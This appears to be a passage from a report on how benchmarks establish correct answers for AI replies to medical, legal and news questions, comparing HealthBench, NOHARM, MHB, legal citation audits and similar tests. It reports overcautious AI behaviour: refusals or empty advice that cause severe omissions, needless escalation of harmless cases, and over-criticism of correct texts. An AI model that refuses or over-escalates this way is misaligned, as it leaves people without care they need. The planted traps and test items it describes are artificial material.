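HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health, each with its own rubric. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares a Chinese benchmark with HealthBench, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote the 48,562 criteria in these rubrics, with a median of 11 per conversation. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, lists five qualities that the criteria cover: accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and following instructions. A HealthBench score therefore measures more than factual accuracy.

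Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checks whether the reply meets each one. The score is the total points for the criteria met, including negative points, divided by the total positive points available.

The invented rubric below applies this method to the example of the person taking warfarin who asks how much ibuprofen to take for a headache. Reply A gives only the usual dose and general advice. Reply B warns about bleeding and suggests another painkiller. Reply C is the most thorough but ends by saying a single ordinary dose of ibuprofen should be fine.

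| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding | +10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Lists signs that need emergency care | +8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Suggests a safer painkiller, such as acetaminophen | +6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Asks about a recent fall or head injury | +4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Uses plain language | +2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Treats an ordinary dose of ibuprofen as acceptable | −9 | −9 | 0 | −9 |
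| Total, out of 30 | | −7 | 18 | 21 |
| Score | | −23% | 60% | 70% |

The rubric catches the omission in Reply A, which none of the error rates in the previous section could. But it ranks Reply C above Reply B, because good points elsewhere in Reply C make up for a dangerous sentence. *ClinConsensus* addresses a related weakness by giving no credit to answers that meet too few of its criteria. *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, deducts five points for failing a safety criterion and one for a formatting fault. Neither rule would necessarily put Reply C below Reply B, but a stricter rule that fails any answer containing a dangerous statement would.

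*GAPS* objects that HealthBench's physicians assigned points without a transparent rationale and that nothing formally links the criteria to the strength of the medical evidence. A reader might ask, for instance, why the bleeding warning in the table above is worth 10 points and the emergency signs 8. Most of HealthBench's conversations come from a language model rather than real patients. Average scores can also hide unreliable behavior. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench is a third below the average.

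Scores from different publications may not be comparable. *MeditronFO* (2026) replaced GPT-4.1 with another grader, and the same model scored 6.4 points lower on HealthBench Consensus than OpenAI had reported. This subset of HealthBench uses only 34 criteria that several physicians validated. Another subset, HealthBench Hard, contains 1,000 difficult conversations.

A later version, HealthBench Professional (2026), uses chats with real clinicians and corrects for length. Longer replies tend to meet more criteria, much as they gain recall on LongFact. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the correction as

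adjusted score = *s* − 0.0000294 × (*ℓ* − 2,000),

where *s* is the original score as a fraction and *ℓ* is the reply's length in characters. A reply of 2,000 characters keeps its score, and each additional 1,000 characters costs 2.94 points out of 100. Claude Opus 5 falls from 67.9 to 57.8, which implies that its replies averaged about 5,500 characters. The correction discourages padding, but it cannot distinguish padding from a necessary warning that takes three sentences to explain.

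### NOHARM and the harm of leaving things out

HealthBench's points reflect general importance, while NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) more directly assesses what could happen to the patient. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) began with 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care physician had written to a specialist for advice. Physicians selected promising cases and altered details to protect patients' identities. Specialists then approved 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties. They also chose ten changes to each case that should not affect the advice, producing 1,000 variants.

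To build the reference answers, the researchers asked eight language models for both good and bad suggestions in each case. They merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a particular drug. A panel of 29 physicians, including 23 specialists, then rated the actions. Three physicians rated each one independently on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Rating | What the physicians think of the action | What counts as an error | Severity | Weight |
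|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Appropriate | Leaving it out | Severe | 24 |
| 8 | Appropriate | Leaving it out | Moderate | 8 |
| 7 | Appropriate | Leaving it out | Mild | 1 |
| 4–6 | Uncertain | Neither | None | 1/3 |
| 3 | Inappropriate | Recommending it | Mild | 1 |
| 2 | Inappropriate | Recommending it | Moderate | 8 |
| 1 | Inappropriate | Recommending it | Severe | 24 |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Otherwise it drops by one level. Wu and colleagues report 95.5% agreement on the appropriate and inappropriate actions, but they count ratings of 7, 8 and 9 as agreement. Physicians can therefore "agree" about an action even if one considers omitting it a mild error and another considers it a severe one. Under a stricter standard, which allows at most one rating to differ and only by one point, agreement was 84%.

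An automatic grader picks out the actions in a model's reply and matches them to the rated list. The main score combines precision and recall. Precision is the weighted share of the model's matched recommendations that are appropriate, and recall is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the model included. A partly correct recommendation, such as the right drug at a different dose, gets half credit.

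In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised canceling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist, and the grader found no errors. Wu and colleagues' example of a weaker reply came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which advised going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive medication.

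The main analysis in the latest version of the paper, from summer 2026, covers 20 language models and four clinical products that search medical literature. Individual models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical products had the lowest error rates, with no significant differences among them. Every model performed worse on the variants, even though the correct advice had not changed.

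The paper's first version, from 2025, had a different set of models and a different main score. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reported these results from it:

| System, first version of NOHARM | Severe errors per 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8 |
| AMBOSS LiSA 1.0, a clinical product | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5 | 14.5 |

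These numbers are not comparable with the newer range, partly because a single case can contain several severe errors.

More than 80% of the severe errors in the latest version were omissions. *Cura 1T* (2026), a report on a medical model, found the same pattern on HealthBench, where its base model lost points mostly by leaving out required content.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing. This adviser could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model they tested. A refusal can therefore be the most harmful answer, even if it looks safe on a hallucination test.

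The importance of the omissions depends on what the reader expects from the reply. The grader often marks an action as missing if the reply only implies it, and many of the missing actions were counseling or follow-up, which a doctor might consider routine or someone else's job. The rates describe what could happen if someone treated the reply as a complete plan, not how often real patients were injured. The ratings come mainly from specialists at academic hospitals.

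Doctors may not fill the gaps themselves. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study in which 101 physicians wrote plans for six cases each. Those with access to GPT-5.4 scored higher than those using conventional resources but lower than leading models working alone, and they often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. A high score for the model may mean even less for patients without medical training, who are less likely to notice a gap.

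### Planting the errors

Testers can avoid some arguments about the right answer by planting a mistake and checking whether the model notices it. *MHB*, the Medical Hallucination Benchmark (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), used Gemini 2.5 Pro to insert traps into HealthBench conversations and write misleading questions about published case reports. The traps fall into 14 types, including invented drugs, nonexistent guidelines, unsafe recommendations and outdated treatments.

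In one dialogue, the user reports severe chest pain and sweating. The assistant originally told the user to call emergency services, but in the altered version it blames stress or fatigue, and the user then asks how best to rest. Another example is a question about the tumor's "CRHI" in a cancer patient's case report, but no such index exists. In both cases, a good reply should reject the false assumption.

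Gemini also wrote the marking criteria, and 60 physicians from leading Chinese hospitals reviewed them. For the chest pain case, the draft criterion was to advise seeking medical attention if symptoms persisted, but the physicians changed it to urging emergency care for a possible heart attack. The finished benchmark has 4,695 samples and 20,288 criteria.

Lu and colleagues define hallucination as plausible but factually incorrect or fabricated information. But they calculate the hallucination rate as the share of assessed criteria that replies fail, so it can also count omissions. For example, one criterion for the question about "CRHI", a fake index, requires the reply to discuss the patient's kidney function. A reply that rejected the index but didn't mention kidney function would add to the hallucination rate even if it contained no false statements.

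The combined rates ranged from 29.1% to 59.0%, as these results for four of the six models show.

| Model | Dialogues | Case reports | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.5% | 34.6% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.7% | 32.3% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.4% | 36.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.3% | 62.4% | 59.0% |

Claude's rate is twice as high on case reports as on dialogues, and Gemini does slightly better than Claude on the reports. The combined rate is closer to the rate for case reports because, judging from these figures, they supplied about 70% of the criteria. With equal weights, Claude's combined rate would be about 26%. The results also call for caution because DeepSeek-R1 marked all the replies, including its own, and Gemini wrote the traps it was later tested on. The models are now well behind the frontier, so the results are better evidence of which traps work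 than of how current products perform.

Another weakness of published benchmarks is that their questions and answers may end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. The model can then repeat the answers it was trained on. *MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tried to avoid this by using unpublished Chinese medical texts from a commercial partner, mostly from an internal encyclopedia. Language models filtered the texts and three licensed medical professionals annotated them. Of the 2,116 texts in the final set, half are correct and half contain a single factual error, such as listing intermittent cardiac arrest as a symptom of varicose veins.

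MedFact gives models texts instead of questions and asks them to decide whether each text contains an error and, if so, to find it. Models often object to correct statements, which He and colleagues call "over-criticism". Since half the texts contain errors, a program that flagged every text would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, for a combined score of 67%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best of the 20 models scored 71%, and medical professionals averaged 75%. The gap was smaller for finding the exact error, where the best model scored 69% and the professionals 70%.

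The texts were deliberately hard, because He and colleagues had removed those that seven leading models all judged correctly. The professionals' modest scores may also mean that some reference answers are debatable. Keeping test material secret is still a sensible precaution, and Wu and colleagues also do this with 70% of NOHARM's cases. When they trained one model to memorize the public cases and gave another the answers, both scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones.

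### Five chatbots and misleading questions

Some researchers have experts judge answers from chatbots that the public already uses. *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (Tiller et al., 2026), a study in *BMJ Open*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in February 2025. Each chatbot answered ten questions on each of five topics: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts per topic rated the answers against predefined criteria.

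Of the 250 answers, 30% were rated "somewhat problematic" and 19.6% "highly problematic". BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the publisher's press release, defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm if followed without professional guidance. The raters also looked for false balance between scientific and unscientific claims. The 19.6% therefore reflects a judgment about potential harm, not the share of answers that contained fabricated facts.

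Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, while closed questions often had one correct answer. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. Overall quality did not differ significantly between the chatbots, although Grok gave more highly problematic answers than chance would predict. The press release gives 58% as Grok's share of highly problematic answers, but ScienceAlert more plausibly gives it as Grok's share of all problematic answers.

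Tiller and colleagues wrote the questions to push chatbots toward misinformation, and acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) summarizes another study, in which four models gave unsafe replies to between 5% and 13% of 222 patient questions. Differences in models and marking may explain part of the gap. The 19.6% does not measure the chance that an ordinary health question to a current chatbot gets a dangerous answer.

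### Should severity replace the error rate?

A plain error rate counts a misspelled drug name and a missed heart attack equally, so there is a strong case for weighting errors in medical advice by severity instead. It is difficult, though, to decide how much worse one error is than another. Suppose Model X makes ten mild errors and Model Y makes one severe error on the same cases. X is ten times worse by a plain count, but Y is worse under NOHARM's weights, with 24 penalty points to X's 10.

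Other weights reverse the two models' order again. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) scores each reply by clinicians' ratings of its worst omission, in equal steps from 1 for no omission to 0 for a life-threatening one. On that scale, a severe omission lowers the score three times as much as a mild one. With that ratio, X would have 10 penalty points and Y would have 3.

Wu and colleagues set NOHARM's ratio of 24 to 1 by trying many combinations of weights and choosing the lowest at which small changes hardly affected the ranking of models. This is a reasonable way to get a stable leaderboard, but the ratio does not estimate how much patients suffer. A hospital choosing a product would want weights that reflect the consequences for its own patients.

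Scoring that heavily penalises missed serious cases can also reward models for escalating too many harmless ones. MedSafe-Dx, a test run by the company Cortico, deducts seven points for missing a serious case and one point for needlessly escalating a harmless one. GPT-5.2 missed only 2% of serious cases but escalated 40% of harmless ones. The six best newer models missed a similar share of serious cases, 1.9% to 2.5%, and escalated 27% to 29% of harmless ones. This trade-off matters to an overcrowded emergency department, but a single severity score would not show it.

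It is better to publish separate counts of mild, moderate and severe errors than to combine them, and to count omissions separately from harmful recommendations. *IatroBench* (2026) gives omissions their own harm score, from 0 to 4. On one of its scenarios about reducing harm from risky behavior, GPT-5.2 scored 4 while four of the other five models scored 1. An overall average could easily hide this difference.

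A plain error rate is still adequate for narrow factual questions, such as which nerve controls chewing. For advice to patients or doctors, the severity of errors should come first, even though measuring it takes a lot of work. NOHARM needed 12,747 physician ratings for 100 cases, and some of those ratings will need revision whenever the guidelines change.

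## How are correct answers established for legal questions?

A legal answer is correct only for a particular place and date, and lawyers expect it to rest on a source that a court would accept. Testers take correct answers from court records or practicing lawyers, or have legal experts read each reply and look up its citations. These methods work well when the law is settled, but where competent lawyers may disagree, the tester has to decide which answers to accept.

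### What a lawyer would check

Much American law consists of past court decisions. A decision by a federal appeals court binds the lower federal courts in its own region, or circuit, but not those elsewhere. If a higher court, or sometimes the same court, later overrules the decision, lawyers say the case is no longer "good law". A decision is authority only for its holding, the point the court actually decided, although the document usually recounts the parties' arguments as well. Someone checking a legal answer therefore needs to know whether the cited case exists, whether it applies in the user's jurisdiction, whether it is still good law, and whether its holding supports the point.

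Magesh and colleagues audited legal research products and found many wrong answers that cited real cases. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research claimed that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI presented a rule on searching cars as current and cited the California case that had abolished it. In a dispute over the online game Second Life, the Westlaw product attributed the defendant's position to the court, which had only reported it. A test that counted only invented cases would have missed all of these errors. Checking answers against their cited sources, as HALLUHARD does for its legal questions, can also miss errors, because a source may not show that a later court overruled it.

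Whether a legal answer is marked correct can depend on the date. Ask Practical Law AI, another of the audited products, answered that people under domestic-violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Magesh and colleagues marked this as a hallucination because the Fifth Circuit had held the federal ban unconstitutional in 2023. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 2024, after which the same answer would have been essentially right. A legal reference answer is therefore of little use without a date.

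### Settled and unsettled questions

Some legal questions have one answer that anyone can look up, such as who wrote the majority opinion in a named case. Bar exam questions also have agreed answers. But appeals courts in different circuits sometimes read the same federal statute differently, and on some questions no court has ruled. If the courts are split, a good answer describes the split and identifies the rule in the user's circuit. If no court has ruled, a good answer states that and sets out the arguments. The reference answer for such a question can do little more than list what a careful lawyer would consider.

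A hedged answer can still be marked wrong. Lexis+ AI answered that the Eleventh Circuit had not definitively settled what employees must prove when they claim retaliation for taking medical or family leave. Magesh and colleagues counted this as a hallucination because the court's most recent decision controlled the question, and the contrary cases were older rulings by lower courts.

Testers therefore have to establish whether a question has a settled answer before they can establish what it is. They could ask two lawyers to answer independently and treat the question as settled only if the lawyers agree, much as SimpleQA did with trivia. Discarding the disputed questions would remove many of those for which lawyers most need research tools, so it would be better to keep them in a separate group, with rubrics that give credit for describing the disagreement correctly.

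### Case records and self-contradiction

In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues ran an early large test of language models' legal knowledge. They drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of federal courts and wrote 14 tasks, ranging from naming the court that decided a case to stating the case's central holding. They put more than 800,000 queries to four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2), and the models answered from memory. All four are now obsolete, but the study still illustrates well how the marking method affects the result.

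For nine tasks, Dahl and colleagues compared the answers with records of each case, such as its court, opinion author and outcome. The hallucination rate was the share of all answers that did not match these records, and refusals did not count as hallucinations. The rate ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The models did worse on cases from lower courts, where most litigants appear.

Marking answers against records takes little effort and is fairly objective, but the questions still need careful design. One task asked whether a case was real, and every case was, so a model that always said yes would have scored perfectly. The models did tend to say yes. Another task asked whether two Supreme Court decisions agreed with each other, and error rates were near 50%, little better than guessing.

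No convenient database records the central holding and factual background of every case. For five tasks about this kind of information, Dahl and colleagues asked each question twice, at a setting that lets the answer vary, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. If they did, at least one had to be false. Answers that agree can also be false, because a model can repeat the same mistake. GPT-4, for example, tended to say that litigation ended with the Supreme Court's decision, although many cases go back to a lower court afterwards. The method therefore gives only a minimum rate of false answers. For questions about central holdings, at least 63% of answers were false.

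Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, later checked how many hallucinations this method had missed. They took 300 of the answers about central holdings, one per case, favoring those that had not contradicted themselves. The original labels classed 115 as not hallucinated and 185 as hallucinated. The researchers checked every answer in Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and confirmed only 42 as not hallucinated. Even if all 42 were among the 115 consistent answers, the other 73, nearly two-thirds, were wrong. Self-contradiction is a useful sign of error, but for these models consistency was poor evidence of accuracy.

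Dahl and colleagues also asked false-premise questions, about a dissent by a judge who had not dissented or the year the Supreme Court overruled a case it had never overruled. Llama 2 scored best by far, but it often rejected the premise by falsely denying that the judge or the case existed, and the scoring rule counted this as a success. A stricter rule would require the model to reject the premise for the right reason.

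### An audit of commercial research products

After earlier tests of models answering from memory, Magesh and colleagues tested products that search a legal database. They registered their 202 questions in advance so that nobody could accuse them of keeping only those the products got wrong.

| Question type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | A question from a bar exam course |
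| Specific to a jurisdiction or time | 70 | A question on which the circuits are split |
| False premise | 22 | Which case established that a pedestrian who blocks sunlight from solar panels can be charged with theft? |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case? |

The reviewers first marked each reply correct, incorrect or a refusal. A single false statement made a reply incorrect, but a true reply that covered only part of the question still counted as correct. The reviewers then checked the citations in the correct replies. A reply was *grounded* if valid sources supported its main points, *misgrounded* if it cited sources that did not support them, and *ungrounded* if it cited none. They classed a reply as *accurate* if it was correct and grounded, *hallucinated* if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and *incomplete* if it was a refusal or ungrounded.

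To test these rules, a fourth reviewer marked 48 replies using only the written instructions. The new marks matched the originals for 85.4% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.77. HealthBench's physicians reached a kappa of only about 0.36. The tasks differ, but the legal reviewers probably agreed more partly because they can read the cited case.

In the published version of the study, Magesh and colleagues report hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for the three commercial products. The last column below is calculated from the others.

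| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same hallucination rate over all questions, but Ask Practical Law AI gave so few complete answers that hallucinations made up nearly half of them. GPT-4, which answered without a database, hallucinated more often than any of the three products.

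Length may account for part of Westlaw's high hallucination rate, since its replies averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. About 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated replies involved a reasoning error, often about passages that seemed relevant. The most common cause for Lexis+ AI was poor retrieval, which affected 47% of its hallucinated replies. For example, when asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term.

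Westlaw's product sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, so a lawyer could check every citation in the reply and find nothing wrong. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the product suppressed citations to cases that Westlaw flags as bad law but kept the sentences that relied on them.

The products did best on false-premise questions, though the marking was lenient because a refusal counted as correct if it mentioned finding no relevant source. But in a trial before the registered test, Ask Practical Law AI accepted the false premise that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented from the 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage, when she had joined the majority. According to Stanford HAI's summary, *AI on Trial* (2024), the product explained the dissent by her views on international copyright.

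### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, from May 2024, tested Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI but not the company's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. Ask Practical Law AI draws on articles by the company's own lawyers, and Thomson Reuters complained in a statement printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) that the tool was not meant for research in cases and statutes. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the study had quoted an executive's boast about hallucinations falling "to nearly zero" without mentioning that he meant the untested product.

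Both criticisms were fair, but Magesh and colleagues replied that Thomson Reuters had refused them access to AI-Assisted Research three times. The company gave them access after the study appeared. AI-Assisted Research, which the company had called the right tool for the job, hallucinated about twice as often as the product it had called unsuitable.

Thomson Reuters then said that its internal tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it" (Artificial Lawyer, *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study*, 2024). LexisNexis told Lerner of Law360 Pulse that its own research had also found a lower hallucination rate. Westlaw would reach only 67% even if every incomplete reply counted as accurate, so different counting of those replies can't explain its gap. The gap must come from the questions, the marking or changes to the product.

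The choice of questions probably matters most. Magesh and colleagues made theirs difficult on purpose. They wanted to know whether retrieval had eliminated hallucinations, as the advertising suggested, and a rate of 17% is enough to show that it had not. But as they say, their rates do not estimate how often ordinary legal queries go wrong, so they cannot predict a law firm's experience. Only the vendors know what their customers ask, so they are best placed to resolve the dispute by publishing a representative sample of questions, with the replies and how they were marked.

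Mike Dahn, who headed product management for Westlaw, argues in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024) that testers should consider how much harm an error does. He prefers the word "errors" because many people take "hallucination" to mean only fabrication. His argument is reasonable, and Magesh and colleagues accept that an overruled case may still give a lawyer a useful starting point. But it hardly justifies advertising that promised to avoid hallucinations. LexisNexis had released a new version of its product by the time the study appeared, so the rates are now evidence about the products of early 2024.

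### False citations in drafted documents

Lawyers and litigants also use models to draft court documents, where citing an invented case can lead to a fine or the dismissal of a claim. Liu and colleagues collected real filings that contained AI-generated false citations, inferred what kind of prompt could have produced them, and gave 92 such prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models. Each model had been the default for free users, who would include many people without a lawyer. In one prompt, the user asks for an objection to a judge's recommendation that a plaintiff pay court fees she says she can't afford.

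The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which Liu and colleagues looked up in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the case name did not match the reference. One draft cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but that volume and page belong to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The hallucination rate is the share of all citations that were hallucinated.

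| Model | Hallucinated citations |
|---|---|
| Early GPT-3.5 models | about 25% |
| Best GPT-4o release, mid-2024 | 1.23% |
| GPT-5.1, late 2025 | 6.57% |

The rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 is statistically significant and may partly reflect a change in what the models cite. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, and the median case it cited had over 500 citations in other sources. For GPT-4o, the median fell as low as 105. Obscure cases can make for a better argument, but they are harder to remember and check. GPT-5.1 is a year old, so its rate doesn't measure how current models perform.

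If errors are independent, a brief with ten citations has about a 49% chance of containing at least one false citation at GPT-5.1's rate, and about a 12% chance at GPT-4o's best rate. Newer models also put more citations in each document. These rates are minimums, because Liu and colleagues did not count as errors real cases that failed to support the point they were cited for.

Liu and colleagues combined their own records with public collections and identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing each year. In October 2025, *VLAIR*, a legal research report from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, counted over 370 reported instances worldwide. The two counts can't be compared to measure growth, because *VLAIR* covers practitioners while Liu and colleagues also include people representing themselves.

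Neither number gives a hallucination rate, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI. Many probably did. Stanford HAI reported in November 2026 that over a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection, show signs of AI use. The counts also include only the false citations that a judge, an opponent or a researcher noticed.

### Can a model check the citations?

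Liu and colleagues next tested whether AI could find such errors before a filing reaches a judge. Their dataset, LePhantomCite, has 1,300 entries. Of these, 1,000 are excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could use chatbots to write them. The researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts. The other 300 entries are the holdings from Dahl and colleagues that they had checked by hand. Of the 4,499 citations in the dataset, 1,107 are false in one of five ways.

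They gave five models tools for searching CourtListener and the web, and also tested Anthropic's Claude Code, which has its own tools, running Opus 4.8. The table shows how many errors of each type the two best systems found.

| Type of false citation | Example | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | A reference to a series of law reports that was never published | 100% | 93.5% |
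| Mismatched case name | *Boone v. Vinson* with the reference for *Cinel v. Connick* | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | Page 511 instead of 514 | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | "Exclusions" where the court wrote "carve-outs" | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | A real case cited for a rule that it does not contain | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Overall, GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4% with the search tools and 58.2% without them. But its precision with the tools was only 40.8%, so about six in ten of the passages it flagged were fine. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 55.0%. Claude Code missed more errors, with a recall of 62.8%, but it had a precision of 76.1% and a higher F1 score of 68.8%. A court clerk who must not miss a fake case might still prefer GPT-5, but a busy lawyer might soon start ignoring its warnings. In ordinary briefs, where far fewer than a quarter of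 citations are false, an even larger share of the warnings would probably be mistaken.

The overall scores give a page number that is off by three the same weight as a case that doesn't exist. The five types also omit the important error of accurately citing a case that a later court has overruled.

Some of the failures had more to do with access to court opinions than with the models. Judicial opinions are public, but the official federal system charges by the page, commercial databases can charge up to $100 per search, and free copies often lack the official page numbers. About a fifth of the opinions the systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. The test also contained 132 correct citations that could not be found in CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them, apparently treating absence from the database as proof of fabrication. GPT-5 flagged 25% and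 confirmed others through web searches. CourtListener also doesn't show whether a case is still good law. People without a lawyer face the same obstacles and are the least able to pay to get around them.

Liu and colleagues had assumed that the original briefs were free of such errors, but some of GPT-5's apparent false alarms turned out to be real mistakes by human lawyers, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*. The researchers then corrected their reference labels.

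### Checking a claim when the opinion is at hand

Access is not a problem when the checker already has the opinion. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models the full text of a decision by New York's highest court and a short claim about it, then asked whether the text supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. Their benchmark, PARCEL, contains 3,396 claims about 85 decisions. The claims imitate the brief explanations that lawyers put in parentheses after a citation, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)".

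A language model wrote 849 claims that the court decisions supported, then altered them, for instance by reversing the outcome, attributing the majority's view to a dissent or adding a precedent that the court never mentioned. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy, 97%, but it may have had an advantage because it had extracted the examples on which the claims were based and apparently wrote the claims too.

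Accuracy scores also don't show how often models make the most dangerous error, which is approving a claim that the source does not support. Together, the seven models approved 4.3% of the claims that the decision refuted but 15.4% of the claims it did not address. Llama 3.3 70B approved nearly half of the unaddressed claims. Models evidently detect contradictions more easily than missing support, and added precedents were the hardest to detect.

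Some of the labels are debatable. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gave only the number of the traffic law section that covers this offense, so Demir and Canbaz labeled the claim as not found in the text. Most models classified it as supported. They were wrong by a strict test of groundedness, but a lawyer who knew the statute would probably accept the description. Testers have to decide how much legal knowledge a reader may bring to the source, even when it is only a few pages long.

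### Comparing AI with lawyers

Vals AI's latest report on legal research compares AI products with lawyers, which the other studies do not do. Large law firms supplied 200 questions typical of their work, with reference answers and the sources they expected. In July 2025, Vals AI put the questions to ChatGPT and three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions within two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians then marked each answer without knowing who or what had written it.

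Accuracy counts for 50% of the overall score, the quality of the sources for 40% and presentation for 10%. The lawyers scored 69% overall, and the four products scored 74% to 78%. On accuracy alone, the three legal products scored 78% to 81%, ChatGPT 80% and the lawyers 71%, according to an Alexi press release on Business Wire. The legal products' main advantage over ChatGPT was in the quality of their sources, for which they scored six points higher on average.

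An answer with minor errors can earn two of the three accuracy points, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that 20% of answers were false. An answer that reaches the wrong conclusion gets nothing for accuracy, but the weights still let it score 50% overall if it cites the right cases and reads well.

The lawyers scored lower than the AI products partly because their answers were shorter. They scored 18% on whether the Federal Trade Commission regulates nonprofits because they gave the general rule but said little about the exceptions. The AI products gave fuller answers and scored 80% to 100%. Yet the lawyers had fewer scores of zero, and they did better when a question depended on professional context. One question was about a "sponsor" who sells through an "unlicensed broker" in California. The lawyers recognized that it was about securities and scored 100%, while some of the products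 took it to be about real estate. Vals AI's reference answer to that question is incomplete because it never says whether the buyer can claim triple damages, which was part of the question.

The choice of participants also limits the result. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results made public. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were missing. In LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), the legal research company vLex said that the test did not suit enterprise products like its own. The scores therefore cover companies that were willing to have them published, and they don't resolve the earlier dispute about Westlaw and Lexis+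 AI. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

One question in a Vals AI study asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The reference answer, dated March 2025, listed Colorado, Maryland and New York, and noted that Colorado's program would end on July 1. Vals AI collected the replies in the first three weeks of July. ChatGPT named two states, by then the correct number, but cited only an article and not the laws.

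## How are correct answers established for news and civic questions?

The correct answer to a question about the news, a tax or an election can change overnight, so testers can't rely on a fixed answer key. Some have journalists judge each reply by the facts on the day the chatbot gave it, and others write new questions every day. Others use claims they already know to be false, or generate questions and answers from a government website. All of these methods still require someone to decide whose account counts as correct.

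### Why a fixed answer key fails

In late May 2025, the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT who the Pope was, and the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Copilot and Gemini. All three named Francis, who had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same reply. A tester using an answer key from March would have marked all three correct.

In a study that the EBU and the BBC published in October 2025, AI assistants had trouble with the number of people killed by the Myanmar earthquake, about two months after it happened. Officials often revise death tolls for weeks, so a reference answer needs a date and the source of the figure.

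Civic information also goes out of date, usually with less publicity. When the British consumer organization Which? asked chatbots about money, ChatGPT referred people looking for lost pensions to a service that no longer exists. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024.

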